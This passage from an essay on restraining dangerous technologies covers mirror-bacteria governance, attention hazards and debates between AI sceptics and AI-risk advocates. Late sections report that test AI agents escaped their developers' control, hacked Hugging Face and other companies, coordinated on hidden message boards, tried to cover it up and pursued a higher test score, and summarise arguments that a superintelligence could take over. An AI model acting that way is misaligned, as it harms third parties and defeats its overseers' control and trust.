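The fullest scientific reply came from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules. Writing in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) accepted that scientists could in principle recreate any organism in mirror form, but disputed that anyone was close to doing so. His group had needed nearly four years to make one fragment of a mirror protein. It had worked since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and was still years from finishing. Nobody had even assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

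The signatories had said most of this themselves, so the two sides disagreed more about what to do than about feasibility. One scientist consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had ever come close to making mirror life. The signatories gave the same fact as a reason to act now.

Zhu compared an early ban to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He proposed waiting until researchers had assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell. Since a mirror cell would be much harder to make, he thought governments would still have time to write rules after that, and they would know more. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, reject this approach. They expect few reliable warning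 signs, and they think containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment first succeeds.

To use invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that scientists ever reach Zhu's checkpoint, and that a ban imposed then would do 20 units of harm because companies and careers would depend on the research. The expected harm of waiting is 10. A narrow ban today that does 2 units of harm is better than waiting, but a broad one that holds back useful drugs and does 15 is worse. Now suppose that one time in ten the checkpoint comes too late to prevent a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. This adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50 to the expected harm of waiting, so even the broad ban is better. The choice therefore depends heavily on how long it would take to get from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one. Adamala and colleagues think that the method for building the first could be reused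 for the second once the mirror parts were available.

### Would it be dangerous?

Other scientists doubted the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, said that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He later told Ornes that it was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, although he wanted the discussion to continue. Zhu pointed out that some of the sugars in living things already come in both mirror-image forms. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than experiments on single mirror molecules suggest.

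According to the British roundtable, the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also keep it from causing harm in some of the ways ordinary bacteria do, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. The signatories answered that unchecked growth inside the body could be enough to kill.

Experiments on mirror molecules could narrow this disagreement, and both sides support them. But the roundtable's participants concluded that scientists would not understand many of the risks unless somebody made the organism. A ban that is supposed to lapse when reassuring evidence appears could therefore last indefinitely, even if the sceptics are right, because it forbids the experiment that would provide the most direct evidence.

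### Where to draw the line

Researchers who make mirror molecules feared that a ban on mirror life would spread to their work. Zhu wrote that dozens of mirror molecules were already in development as possible drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

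The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. It would greatly speed up the production of mirror proteins for drug research, but it would also be an essential part of a mirror cell. Adamala and others would stop research at that point, while Zhu would continue. He has worked on a mirror ribosome for about a decade, so he knows the difficulties better than almost anyone, but he is also among those who would lose the most from the rule.

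Even the signatories disagreed about how to handle such precursors. Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, wrote *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) with three other scholars. The five wanted a more nuanced public debate than the one about a ban, with points in the research at which people would decide whether it should go further.

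### What institutions did

The warning had an unusually quick effect. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies held a workshop. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), treat questions about mirror molecules separately from those about mirror cells.

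UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund work leading to them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several other American funders took similar positions, while the main British funding body only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and put it within reach of more people.

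Most of these steps were recommendations or funders' own decisions, and none would bind a determined private group. Diplomats and scientists were still discussing the form of any wider rules in 2026. At a debate in Geneva that year, an adviser to GESDA argued for a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping global framework (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

Still, the people best placed to build mirror bacteria stopped trying. The two signatories writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise found no group known to be working on it. Joy's call for relinquishment achieved nothing comparable. He asked researchers to give up whole fields that companies expected to be lucrative, whereas the signatories asked them to give up one distant goal, and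 the signatories included many of the people who would have pursued it. Nobody can build mirror bacteria yet, so it is not known whether this restraint would last once somebody could.

### Attention hazard

A public warning that a technology is feasible also informs people who might want to use it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this an attention hazard, which he defines as a risk created merely by drawing attention to a particularly potent idea, even if the idea is already "known". Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and little idea which would work best, so experts who publicly discuss their society's greatest weaknesses narrow the search.

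The best-known evidence comes from al-Qaeda. ArtsJournal (2004) recounts how Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, paid $1,100 in Afghanistan for two computers that thieves had taken from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand documents. Cullison and his colleague Andrew Higgins based a series of articles on these documents.

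The files included a letter of 15 April 1999 from Zawahiri to al-Qaeda's military commander about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, although these weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings that they were easy to make.

Zawahiri had almost certainly heard of such weapons before the warnings. He was a doctor, Iraq had used poison gas in the 1980s, and a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The warnings probably persuaded him that the weapons were worth al-Qaeda's time, which is the effect Bostrom describes. The letter is one man's account, written to a colleague whose support he wanted, and al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. But it does show that terrorists were listening and said a warning had influenced them.

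Zawahiri said that the claim that the weapons were easy to make caught his attention. The warning about mirror bacteria gave a terrorist much less reason to begin, because it described something that nobody could make and that might cost a billion dollars. This advantage will shrink if mirror bacteria become easier to make and the warnings continue. Critics of warnings about artificial intelligence similarly complain that the warnings attracted founders of AI companies.

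### Publication or silence

Whether a warning is worth the attention it draws depends largely on who would otherwise have built the technology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that well-meaning researchers have a 20 per cent chance of creating a dangerous organism within 30 years if nobody warns them. If a warning cuts that to 2 per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance that someone malicious creates it, the total danger falls from 20 per cent to 3. But if no well-meaning researcher had wanted to create the organism, and the danger started at 0.5 per cent, the warning would increase the total, because it could remove at most 0.5 percentage points while adding 1.

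Mirror bacteria resembled the first case. Public agencies had funded the early work, and the scientists involved had not recognised the danger. A private warning could have reached the few laboratories already interested, but not the students and funders who would take up the idea later.

The signatories published almost three years after Relman and Esvelt first discussed the danger, and the group spent much of that time consulting specialists in private. In the second half of 2024 its members briefed the White House, American security agencies, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass said. This gave officials some time to prepare before the press coverage, but nobody outside these circles could check the argument until it was public.

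Complete secrecy was never really possible, because chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in 1992 that natural enemies could not attack an escaped mirror organism, and *Wired* had described the threat in 2010. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

Secrecy would also have obstructed governance. Funders cannot refuse to support research because of a danger they have not heard of, and governments cannot negotiate a ban without saying what they want to ban. Kalra and colleagues call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are spread around the world and a country that hid its research would lead its rivals to suspect it was developing a weapon. They want the United States to share its risk assessments with China and commit not to develop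 mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so.

This last recommendation reverses the reasoning that led Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb. A government could hope to be safer with a hydrogen bomb than without one, but a mirror bacterium that spread would infect its makers' own people and crops. Conceding that mirror bacteria are feasible therefore gives a government little reason to race to build them, as long as the government believes that nobody could control them. Kalra and colleagues think that some people might pursue mirror life because they reject the scientists' concerns or imagine that they could use it as a controllable weapon. Public reassurance that the danger is exaggerated could encourage those people more than the original warning would.

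None of this shows whether the 2024 warning has attracted anyone, and a group that it did attract would have good reason to hide. The British roundtable noted that existing health surveillance could not detect mirror life. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now have a way to detect it. That might help find an escaped organism, but it could not reveal a group that had read the warning and was only making plans.

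## Artificial intelligence: disputing that it works

By December 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Critics who want to restrain the companies that make such products can point to what the products do badly, which nobody could do with molecular assemblers or mirror bacteria. Many say that the companies' claims are false and that people are getting hurt because others believe those claims.

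### The case against the companies' claims

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They regard "AI" as a marketing term for several different kinds of automation, such as deciding who gets bail, matching faces, recommending films, transcribing speech and generating text. In their view, selling these under one name encourages people who are impressed by a fluent chatbot to trust a program that decides who receives benefits.

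Their opening examples are two false face-recognition matches in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after a search of 49 million photographs matched his driving licence to a video of a theft that someone else had committed. The detectives admitted the mistake only when he held the picture of the thief beside his face. In February 2023 police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match, although the thief in the video was not visibly pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, and most of the known false matches have involved Black people.

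This is a danger from reliance, but Williams was harmed by the police's reliance rather than his own. Public criticism would have helped him only if it had convinced the detectives, so critics may still need a law even after most people have stopped believing the marketing.

Bender and Hanna make a similar argument about work. *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, says that AI will not take your job but will make it a lot worse. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly because they feared that studios would have a chatbot draft a script and then pay a writer the lower rate for rewriting it. This could happen even if the draft was bad, as long as a producer was willing to use it.

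Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, said in a December 2025 speech that AI can't do your job, but that "an AI salesman can convince your boss to fire you" and replace you with it anyway. He published the speech on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. He gave the example of a hospital that uses AI to check its radiologists' work. If they looked again whenever its reading differed from theirs, they might read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100 and miss fewer tumours. Doctorow, who has cancer, would be delighted with that. But it would make radiology more expensive, and he thinks investors are paying for a version in which the hospital fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year and gives half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists would approve the machine's diagnoses at high speed and take the blame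 for its mistakes.

People are bad at watching for rare errors. Doctorow points out that airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but often miss the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle past them. A machine that is usually right is hard to supervise for the same reason, and improving it can make the results worse. Suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in every 100 cases, and staff check 90 per cent of its answers and catch every mistake they check. On average, one mistake in 100 cases gets through. A better version makes only 2 mistakes, but staff trust it more and check just 20 per cent of its answers, so 1.6 get through. If the program improves until it makes fewer than one mistake in 100 cases, fewer mistakes reach patients than at the start, even if nobody checks its answers.

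The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio blamed some of this misplaced trust on people who fear AI. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) described conferences about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most intellectual work. Speakers there repeatedly said AGI was six to ten years away. He thought these forecasts made current systems seem robust enough for jobs they could not do, and wrote that "one of the biggest risks of AGI stems from believing in it". He did not consider the speakers frauds, and he admitted that they had been better than sceptics at persuading lawmakers and journalists.

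Salvaggio's argument resembles the charge of criti-hype, but the harm is more specific. Someone who expects superhuman machines soon will plausibly trust today's machines too much, but warnings that machines may deceive their users could also reduce trust. Salvaggio gave no evidence about which effect is larger.

Some of the harms in *The AI Con* come from systems that worked as their users wanted. The book describes apps that turn a photograph of a classmate into a fake nude, and a system that greatly expanded the number of targets the Israeli military could select in Gaza. "Con" describes these systems poorly, and exposing the sales pitch would do little to stop them.

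### Newton's two camps

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton belonged to the second group. He thought the main reason to be sceptical of technology companies was that "they might actually succeed in what they are trying to build".

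Newton cited the number of people using chatbots and the $250 billion that companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year. He also listed things AI had done in 2024, such as halving a bank's customer losses from scams and reproducing the lost voice of a patient with a degenerative disease. To show that harm was growing too, he quoted Amazon's head of security, who said that over six or seven months attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million a day.

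Newton complained that the first camp was "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while engineers kept raising the ceiling. His main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published questions that two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, got badly wrong. By 2023 a later model, GPT-4, answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that companies often train new models on the examples critics publish, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

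In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objected that the two camps were a false dichotomy, because a system can be both overrated and dangerous. A program that can't tell fact from falsehood can still produce propaganda, and an army might choose targets with one that invents things. Marcus also complained that Newton's list mixed chatbots with other kinds of software. His doubts were about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word.

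Marcus then argued in the alternative. He would bet a lot that large language models were reaching diminishing returns, "but I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He said that if there was even a 5 per cent chance he was wrong, governments should start preparing immediately, because a global treaty might take ten years to negotiate. His argument is consistent, and the potential harm is enormous, as such an argument requires. But its two halves support different laws. Errors in a program that screens job applicants are a reason for testing and liability, while a treaty makes sense mainly for machines far more capable than those he was criticising.

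David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, makes a similar distinction in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He describes two ways that a new technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but have unexpected results when many people use it, or institutions can come to depend on it before anyone has fixed its flaws. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported a debate about privacy that took for granted that the system worked. In 2024, after police departments had spent millions of dollars on it, the paper reported an audit that found it was wasting New York officers' time. The privacy question was also worth asking, because the microphones had recorded a street argument in Massachusetts, which invaded privacy however badly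 they located gunfire.

Karpf also pointed out that AI's promoters had made bad predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Nine years later Doctorow reported that the United States had 32,000 radiologists. Karpf suggested being less forgiving of wrong predictions backed by more power and money. That is a sensible way to decide whose claims to check first, but it does not help determine whether those claims are true.

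Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, thought Newton had misdescribed almost all AI sceptics. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts sceptics into groups, at least nine by Willison's (2024) count. For most of the groups, Riley asked whether they believe AI is fake. He answered "kind of" for one, which he called the neo-Luddite wing, and no for the others. Some of the sceptics' objections depend on AI working. For example, some teachers worry that students will use chatbots to avoid thinking, which requires chatbots that can write an essay.

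### If AI is fake, what is there to do?

Newton's label fitted few of the experts, but it came closer to describing their arguments as other people repeated them. Dan Kagan-Kans collected examples in *The left is missing out on AI*, an early 2026 article for Transformer. *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1* had all published articles claiming that chatbots merely predict or rearrange words.

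Kagan-Kans traced this view largely to Bender, who had argued that a model trained only on text "cannot in principle" learn meaning, because it never connects words to the things they describe. He replied that this is a philosophical claim, which no improvement in the models could refute, and that many people who repeat it think they are describing what the machines can do. A computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess whether or not it understood the game, and someone who accepts Bender's view of meaning can still expect language models to take over a great deal of paid work.

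Kagan-Kans's political objection was that "if AI is fake, nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth". In autumn 2025 *N+1* had predicted that AI's improvement "will stall" and that the bubble would burst. Readers who believed this had no reason to plan for mass unemployment or negotiate a treaty about superintelligence.

That conclusion follows when the danger comes from the technology working, but not when it comes from people relying on it. Cities needed to stop buying ShotSpotter precisely because it didn't work. Doctorow wanted to "pop" the bubble quickly, rather than have people wait, by attacking the belief that AI can do people's jobs. He also wanted to restore unions' right to bargain with every employer in an industry at once.

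Doctorow's plan would restrict AI by making investors doubt the companies' claims. The companies would then have less money to build data centres, and no government would have to act. He dismissed warnings about AI ending the world partly because they would not reduce investment. No company expects to earn anything from killing everyone, he said, so banning it would not cost the industry "a dime in investment capital". But a safety law can still cost a company money, for example by delaying a profitable model until it passes a test.

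The plan also depends on convincing investors, who have a strong incentive to find out whether the products work. If the doubters are wrong, workers will be unprepared. Doctorow acknowledged that if AI could do people's jobs, society would have to "figure out what to do with all these technologically unemployed people". He did not say how, because he did not think AI could do those jobs.

Brian Merchant, a journalist and historian of the Luddites, denied that the left was missing out. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* cites successful local campaigns against data centres, popular state laws, wide support for the Hollywood strikes, and polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. Aftermath, a news site, also replied to Kagan-Kans that people generally dislike AI, whatever their politics.

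This is good evidence that people dislike AI, but not that they think it doesn't work. The screenwriters went on strike because they expected studios to use it. Neighbours can object to the electricity and water a data centre consumes whether or not they think its chatbots give right answers. Merchant himself partly attributed the public's concern to AI executives' statements that they intended to automate the world's jobs. People would hardly find those statements alarming unless they half believed them. Merchant did not think AI was useless either. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he said there was little controversy over whether it could write code.

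Catherine Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter. At least not politically", because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme either way. Her group leads a coalition of more than 40 organisations in California that assumes AI will have profound effects. She thinks dismissing AI is a liability because campaigners cannot rally people around rules for a technology they have called unimportant. She also thinks conservatives speak more effectively about children, relationships and the dignity of work, while the left talks about "algorithmic bias".

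Bracy's approach works for laws that would be worth having whatever the forecast, such as a right to appeal against an automated decision. It is less useful when the forecast determines how much to do. A government that expects AI to eliminate 2 per cent of jobs can rely on retraining and ordinary unemployment benefits, but one that expects it to eliminate 40 per cent needs a different tax system. Campaigners can put off choosing between such forecasts for a while, but they have to choose before they can design the new tax system.

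### Testing the critics' claims

The prediction that AI progress would stall quickly failed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score had been 2 per cent before OpenAI's o3 model appeared and 24 per cent after. Forecasters expected 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected scores to rise from 24.5 per cent to 60, but scores reached 72.6. They underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that forecasters had expected leading AI companies to earn only about half as much as they did.

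The AI Futures Project was mainly grading AI 2027, its own scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's revenue would be $18 billion a year. It reached a rate of about $20 billion, although the company's market value grew more slowly than predicted. Revenue is weaker evidence against Doctorow than test scores are, because he thinks salesmen are persuading bosses to buy systems that don't work.

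Marcus had objected that models might be memorising the answers to published questions. Memorisation cannot explain a result that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Computers constantly multiply grids of numbers called matrices. The company's AlphaEvolve system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method dating from 1969 needed. Nobody had found this before, so AlphaEvolve could not have copied it from its training data. Salvaggio attributed many apparent improvements in AI to tricks of presentation, but anyone can check that this method works. However, AlphaEvolve combines language models with a program that tests their suggestions, so it resembles the hybrid systems that Marcus had recommended.

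Software provides a more direct test of Doctorow's claims. He had said that AI was useful for fiddly tasks that are easy to check, while experienced programmers should do the difficult parts. METR, a research group, measures progress by the length of the programming tasks that AI can finish 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a person would need. The AI Futures Project found that this length was growing about two-thirds as fast as on the graph it had first published with AI 2027. That graph contained an error, and growth was slightly ahead of a similarly rapid forecast from the project's own model. AI was taking on longer tasks, which does not fit Doctorow's picture of a tool for small chores. But at that threshold it still fails one time in five, so his worry about the person who has to approve its work remains.

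| Critics' claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress is about to stall | Wrong |
| AI cannot do skilled work | Wrong for mathematics and much programming |
| AI cannot do a whole job | Unsettled, and different for each job |
| Predicting text cannot produce understanding | Untouched, because it is not a claim about performance |
| Investment in AI is a bubble | Unsettled, since investors can overpay for something useful |
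| People trust unreliable systems too much | Still stands |
| AI makes biased decisions | Still stands where engineers have not fixed the fault |
| People will misuse AI | Still stands, and matters more as AI improves |
| AI gives a few companies too much power | Still stands, and matters more as AI improves |

More accurate AI could answer the objection to bias. A perfectly accurate face-matching program would not have led police to Williams, although it would let them follow anyone they liked. The objections to misuse and concentrated power depend on AI being good at something. A company whose AI can do most legal work has more power over lawyers than one whose AI invents cases. Critics who insist that AI will never be able to do most legal work therefore weaken their own argument about who should own it.

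### How critics adjusted

Kagan-Kans had criticised *The Nation*, among other magazines, for publishing the claim that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. In September 2026 *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), with the advice to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively" in its summary. A magazine can publish writers who disagree with each other, so this does not show that any particular critic had changed their mind.

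Futrelle wrote after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack together on secret message boards they had built, and had tried to cover it up. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one.

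These incidents are hard to fit into an argument about whether AI works. The agents were skilled enough to break into another company's systems, but also unreliable, since OpenAI did not want them to do this. Futrelle noted that they showed good coordination and persistence but no superhuman intelligence. A sceptic could doubt that superintelligence was near and still find the break-in alarming.

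Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), published in June to accompany his book, reports that Doctorow considers it "a blind alley" to worry about whether AI can do your job. He still thought the danger was that salesmen would persuade bosses to buy systems that could not do what was promised.

In November, the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix questioned what people were protesting against. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes posters at recent protests that showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics about how much water chatbots use. Activists who vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. The paper argues that no single thing called "AI" connects these targets, and that protesters who treat it as one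 powerful and independent force repeat the companies' own description of it and help to sell it.

They also think this description helps companies avoid blame. In their view, calling the agents "rogue" made the attack on Hugging Face sound like a quirk of the machines, when it was a failure of OpenAI's security. Futrelle treated the same attack as a warning about what the machines could do. Both readings can be right, because a company has more reason to contain the agents it tests if they are capable of hacking.

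Luccioni and LaCroix's most useful example concerns climate change. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They reply that the programs most useful to climate scientists are mostly small predictive models, while companies are building huge data centres for language models. If they are right, a government could limit the data centres without losing much climate research. Separating the technologies in this way reduces the benefits lost to a restriction, as it did when scientists proposed banning mirror bacteria but not mirror molecules.

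The paper goes too far in saying that policies to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". It reports that the European Union's AI Act, which covers a very broad category, has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do so. It also reports that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction amid public opposition. Protests against "AI" may also have made the companies' products seem more impressive, but the paper does not measure that effect.

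The paper's evidence about performance is partly out of date. To show that AI's benefits at work are unproven, it cites a study in which programmers expected AI tools to speed up their work by 24 per cent but took 19 per cent longer. The study tested tools from early 2025, and the paper appeared well over a year later.

Luccioni and LaCroix want people to name the exact technology they are discussing, and companies to disclose how much energy and human labour their systems use. They want courts to apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and copyright, and legislators to write narrow laws for particular uses. They cite a British law against models that generate images of child sexual abuse and a Colorado law on discrimination in automated hiring. Most of these measures would be worth having whether or not AI keeps improving. But laws about particular uses apply only once somebody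 puts a system to those uses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a law about hiring or images would not have covered them, and a negligence suit could have begun only after the damage was done.

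## Artificial intelligence: conceding that it will work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Unlike Doctorow, who worries about salesmen exaggerating what AI can do, they want a ban because they expect companies to succeed in building superintelligence. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

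Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Programmers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will aim for. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food in much the same way, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained machine's aims to overlap with its makers' intentions during training and diverge later. They argue that a superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to spare people who were using resources it wanted, and that people could not stop it.

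The book gives no date for this. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay critical of Yudkowsky's movement, notes that he has spoken against predicting dates, though many of his followers do it. Without a date, no deadline can pass and discredit the book, as Joy's 20-year deadline did, but the ban has to start now and has no obvious end.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would put every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest setting the threshold at about eight of the best chips of 2024, and say governments must be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

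### Can anyone stop it?

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim that nobody can stop a technology, arguing that governments do so all the time. Private companies may not enrich uranium without official oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States regulates medicines, housing and even hairdressers. They think much of this regulation goes too far, and that American drug regulators kill more people by delaying medicines than they save. They find it absurd that a society that obstructs so many useful things would fail to obstruct a lethal one.

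A companion page, *Are you anti-technology?*, supports nuclear power and would let informed volunteers risk their own lives on a "mad invention". It objects to superintelligence because the people building it would risk the whole species.

They also argue that the ban could be narrow. People could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and medical AI could continue under supervision if it avoided "dangerous generality". Few people own dozens of top AI chips, so most would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. Better ways to check what chips are doing would let governments permit more. In the inequality at the start, they put q, the chance of catastrophe if the technology works, close to 1. The benefits of superintelligence then hardly count, because nobody would survive to enjoy them.

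Their examples show that governments can slow a technology or limit who uses it, but if the book's title is right, a ban on superintelligence would have to stop everyone, which is much harder. Nuclear controls have held the number of countries with nuclear weapons to nine, a considerable success, but on that view a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing within 50 years. Someone who shares the authors' estimate of the danger would still gladly accept those odds.

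Landau-Taylor disputes the claim that most people would hardly notice a ban. As researchers find more efficient methods, a dangerous system needs fewer chips, so the legal limit has to keep falling. If the number needed halved every year, a limit of eight chips would have to drop to one after three years. To slow this fall, the plan would also ban the research, which would require inspectors to police ideas, as Joy's plan did. Yudkowsky hopes that people with enhanced intelligence will eventually solve the problem, but Landau-Taylor thinks 50 years would be a wildly optimistic schedule for producing them, and he expects a ban to need worldwide surveillance for a century or more. He does grant that the plan would help if all its premises were true, which he does not think is the case for any rival proposal.

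### Asking for brakes

Other advocates grant that AI will become extremely powerful but ask for less. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement cited leading companies' stated intention to build superintelligence within the coming decade as evidence that the danger was near. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Because of the second condition, solving the safety problem would not by itself end the prohibition, which was also true of the 2019 proposal on gene editing.

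On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, and were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading developers made the next appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it, and Willison (2026) put the total number of signatories at 1,324 a few days later.

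The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Developing such tools requires much less sacrifice than using them, so the request makes sense even to someone who thinks a dangerous acceleration fairly unlikely. OpenAI endorsed it, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that AI might someday speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

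In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared legislators to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now produced most of the leading developers' code. He argued that action was urgent because AI was advancing much faster than politics.

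On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next.
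- The government would have powers to pace the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed, and that careful developers and governments can make the risks "very small". He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him that AI will be enormously powerful, but disagree about whether anyone can control it. That is why they want a ban, while he wants to limit how fast AI is developed.

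### The developers as witnesses

Advocates who concede that AI will work can quote the people building it. Four nonprofit groups quoted them in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

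Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the companies' warnings of catastrophe and then says, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's phrase "civilization destruction". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper that called human-level AI plausible by 2030 and listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In an investor filing that week, Anthropic had said that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

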